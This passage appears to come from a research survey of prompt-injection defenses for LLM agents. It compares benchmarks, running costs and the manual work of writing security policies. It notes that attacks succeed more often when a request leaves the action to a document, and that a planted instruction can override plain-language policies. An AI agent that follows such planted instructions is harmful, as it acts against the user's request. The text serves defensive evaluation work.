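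Attack success also depends on how much the user's request specifies. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into those that state the action and its details, those that leave the details to be read from a document, and those that leave the action itself to the document. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last kind. The researchers note that people typically delegate details, so a benchmark of precise requests will underestimate the risk.

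Two newer benchmarks suggest that AgentDojo results may not carry over to other settings. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests Progent, CaMeL and other defenses on more open-ended shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports that AgentDyn found problems with assigning policies and with blocking legitimate work. *INFUSE* (October 2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style policy to agents that run shell commands. Neither measurably improved security across five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task in each test. The CaMeL-style version only gated commands and left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so INFUSE did not test the full system. The result is consistent with the gap between commands and their effects that Tether was built to address.

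### Running costs

The security checks add little time. Across 100,000 PACT checks, 99% took less than 272 microseconds, which is negligible beside a query to a language model. The main expense is the extra planning. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.38 cents for a basic agent with labels, 1.54 cents for FIDES and 3.86 cents for Prudentia. The number of turns rose from 2.9 to 4.5 and then 6.2. The costs are small for one task, and the researchers had not tried to reduce them.

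The overhead can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-style agent and 29.6 times for a FIDES-style one. CaMeL plans once at the start, while FIDES sends the full history back to the planner at every step. This lets FIDES change plans during a task, but its overhead rises with the number of steps.

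### Writing the labels and policies

Benchmarks don't measure the human work of preparing a defense. Costa and colleagues wrote wrapper functions to label the output of AgentDojo's tools, chose a policy for each tool, and tuned the main model's instructions by hand on the workspace tasks. Shi and colleagues' handwritten policies had the best security, but the score doesn't include the time spent writing them. Fan and colleagues are unusual in reporting their preparation time, which was 75 minutes for 15 tools, or five minutes per tool, but the people who did the work had designed the contract format.

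Automating the writing of security rules shifts the errors to the system that generates them. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, which uses a language model to generate rules and found only 70.96% of the necessary ones. Progent did better on AgentDojo, where the tasks are short and the tools well described. Wang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary users can write formal policies at all. Many products therefore accept policies in plain language but rely on the agent's own model to follow them, so a planted instruction may override both the policy and the user's request.

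The people who design a defense usually also write its test policies, as Kravchenko and colleagues did for APPA. They know the benchmark's tools and can see which attacks get through, so their scores probably show what the defense can do with an expert's help. Zhou and colleagues propose standard policies that different agents could share. Differences in scores would then reflect the mechanism more than the policy writer's skill. A fair test of effort would also give each method to the same group of outside developers, with the same tools and a time limit, before they saw the attacks.
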